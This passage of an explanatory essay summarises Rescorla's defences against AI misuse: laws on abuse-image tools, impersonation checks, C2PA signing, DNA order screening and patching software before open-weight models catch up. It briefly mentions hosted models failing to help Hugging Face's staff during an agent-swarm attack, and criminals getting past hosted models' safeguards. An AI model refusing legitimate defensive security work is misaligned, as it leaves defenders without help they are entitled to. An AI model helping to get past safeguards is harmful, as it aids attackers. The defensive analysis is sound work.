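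British legislation introduced in 2025 goes further by creating an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence includes possession, so it applies to a private copy on a home computer, though the police still have to find it. The EU's rules for companies barely affect such copies. The offence doesn't cover a general image model just because someone could misuse it, so it doesn't apply to most open-weight models.

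The British government also proposed letting approved organisations, including child protection charities, legally test models for their ability to make such images.

Closing one service can just move its users to another. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A well-known site for such images shut down at about the same time, after a company it relied on withdrew its services. But research by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which Rescorla cites, indicates that activity moved to other sites and did not fall overall. Banning a whole category of apps may work better than shutting sites one at a time, at least with people who would give up if they couldn't find such an app in the app store. A ban won't stop a hobbyist who runs an image model at home, though they may be prosecuted for publishing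 the results.

### Checks against impersonation

Even a flawless fraudulent email about a supplier's new bank account can fail if the accounts department has a firm rule to phone the supplier, on the number already in its files, before changing any payment details. The bank can also compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, as most British banks and banks in the euro area now do. These checks work equally well whether the email was written by a person, a hosted model or one stripped of its safeguards. The name check fails if the fraudster controls an account in a convincing name, and the phone check fails if a hurried employee skips the call.

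Private individuals have fewer routines to protect them. Rescorla mentions a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after hearing a fake of her daughter's voice say she was in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who sent several million francs to someone using a copy of his partner's voice. Phone companies can attach a digital signature to the caller's number, which makes it harder for a criminal to fake the daughter's number, but this doesn't help if the criminal poses as the daughter from a new number and claims to have lost her phone.

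Rescorla recommends wider use of these signatures, clearer warnings about unverified calls, and digital identity documents that let callers prove their names. He doesn't expect a complete solution, since the same tricks worked before AI.

Software for detecting fakes is less promising. Rescorla reports very high error rates, and a forger can run a fake through the detector and revise it until it passes. Some hosted image generators watermark everything they make, but people have found ways to remove the watermarks, and open-weight models don't have to add them.

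To counter fake news pictures and videos, he prefers to label genuine recordings. Under a standard called C2PA, the camera signs each picture and the editing software adds a signature for each change, so a reader's device can check the picture's history. A government could use C2PA for official statements, and readers could then be suspicious of any that lacked a signature. But most cameras don't yet sign anything, and social networks often remove the signatures, so an unsigned video of a private person is probably an ordinary video. A determined forger may also extract the signing key from a camera and use it to sign fakes.

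### Screening DNA orders and weapons materials

Building a weapon takes materials as well as knowledge, and Rescorla thinks the main defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has to be controlling the materials. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In one experiment, two physicists designed a plausible bomb from published research alone, but getting the nuclear material would have been much harder. A model that explained bomb design would add little risk as long as governments guard that material well.

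Controls on materials leave more gaps for chemical and biological weapons, because many of the starting materials are easy to get and the hard part is the laboratory work, which a model could help with.

DNA synthesis is one of the better places to check for misuse. Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to order. The company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and can ask unfamiliar customers who they are and what the DNA is for. These checks would stop many lone attackers who don't belong to a laboratory, whichever model they used.

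Screening DNA orders wouldn't stop someone who finds a supplier that doesn't screen, has a synthesis machine, or plans an attack that needs no ordered DNA, such as a chemical one. AI may also make dangerous orders harder to detect. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3 per cent still matters, because one success could kill many people. Screening therefore reduces the risk of releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge, but it can't replace data filtering or the option of withholding the model.

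### Repairing software before open models catch up

For hacking, open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by roughly four to seven months, which gives defenders a head start. They have to use the hosted model to search their software for flaws, repair what it finds and get the repairs installed. If these take *f*, *r* and *i* months, and the lag is *L*, defenders finish in time when

*f* + *r* + *i* < *L*.

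Suppose a company takes one month to find a flaw and another to repair it, and a hospital takes three more to install the update. The hospital is safe if the lag is seven months, but exposed for a month if it is four.

This calculation is too optimistic about the hospital, because attackers can learn from published repairs, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. Defenders can use the lag to find and fix flaws in private, but once a repair is public they should install it within days. Browsers do this automatically, but a hospital scanner may need its manufacturer's approval for every update, so keeping it off the wider network may be safer.

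Rescorla expects attackers to stay ahead for some time. He argues that they have similar tools and will often find the same flaws before anyone can distribute a repair. He recognises that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, but regards this as a special case because Mozilla had early access to the model. However, developers of hosted models could give many more software makers early access during the lag before open models catch up. His objection is stronger where criminals can get past a hosted model's safeguards, because then they don't have to wait for an open one.

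There is too much software to check in a few months, so Rescorla would start with hospitals, power, water and transport, and with widely used open-source programs that no large company supports. Many of these have very little money for security, so he wants governments to identify the most important ones, coordinate the work and help pay for it.

AI might also remove whole classes of flaw by rewriting old programs in safer languages such as Rust. Such rewrites used to be too expensive in most cases, but programmers recently used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite Bun, a tool for running web code, in Rust in under two weeks. It is still uncertain whether these rewrites are more secure, because people can't carefully review that much new code so quickly.

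Defenders may need open-weight models as well. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, taking tens of thousands of automated actions. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but this didn't work. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) therefore advises companies to set up their own open model in advance. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which benefits when companies use open models, but a security team can't wait during an attack for a provider to decide whether its questions are legitimate.

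Repairing a flaw stops every attacker who depends on it, including an expert with the best stripped model. It doesn't stop someone who finds a new flaw or tricks an employee into revealing a password. Against those attackers, a company has to watch for unusual activity and limit what each account can do. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack on a network that nobody was monitoring.
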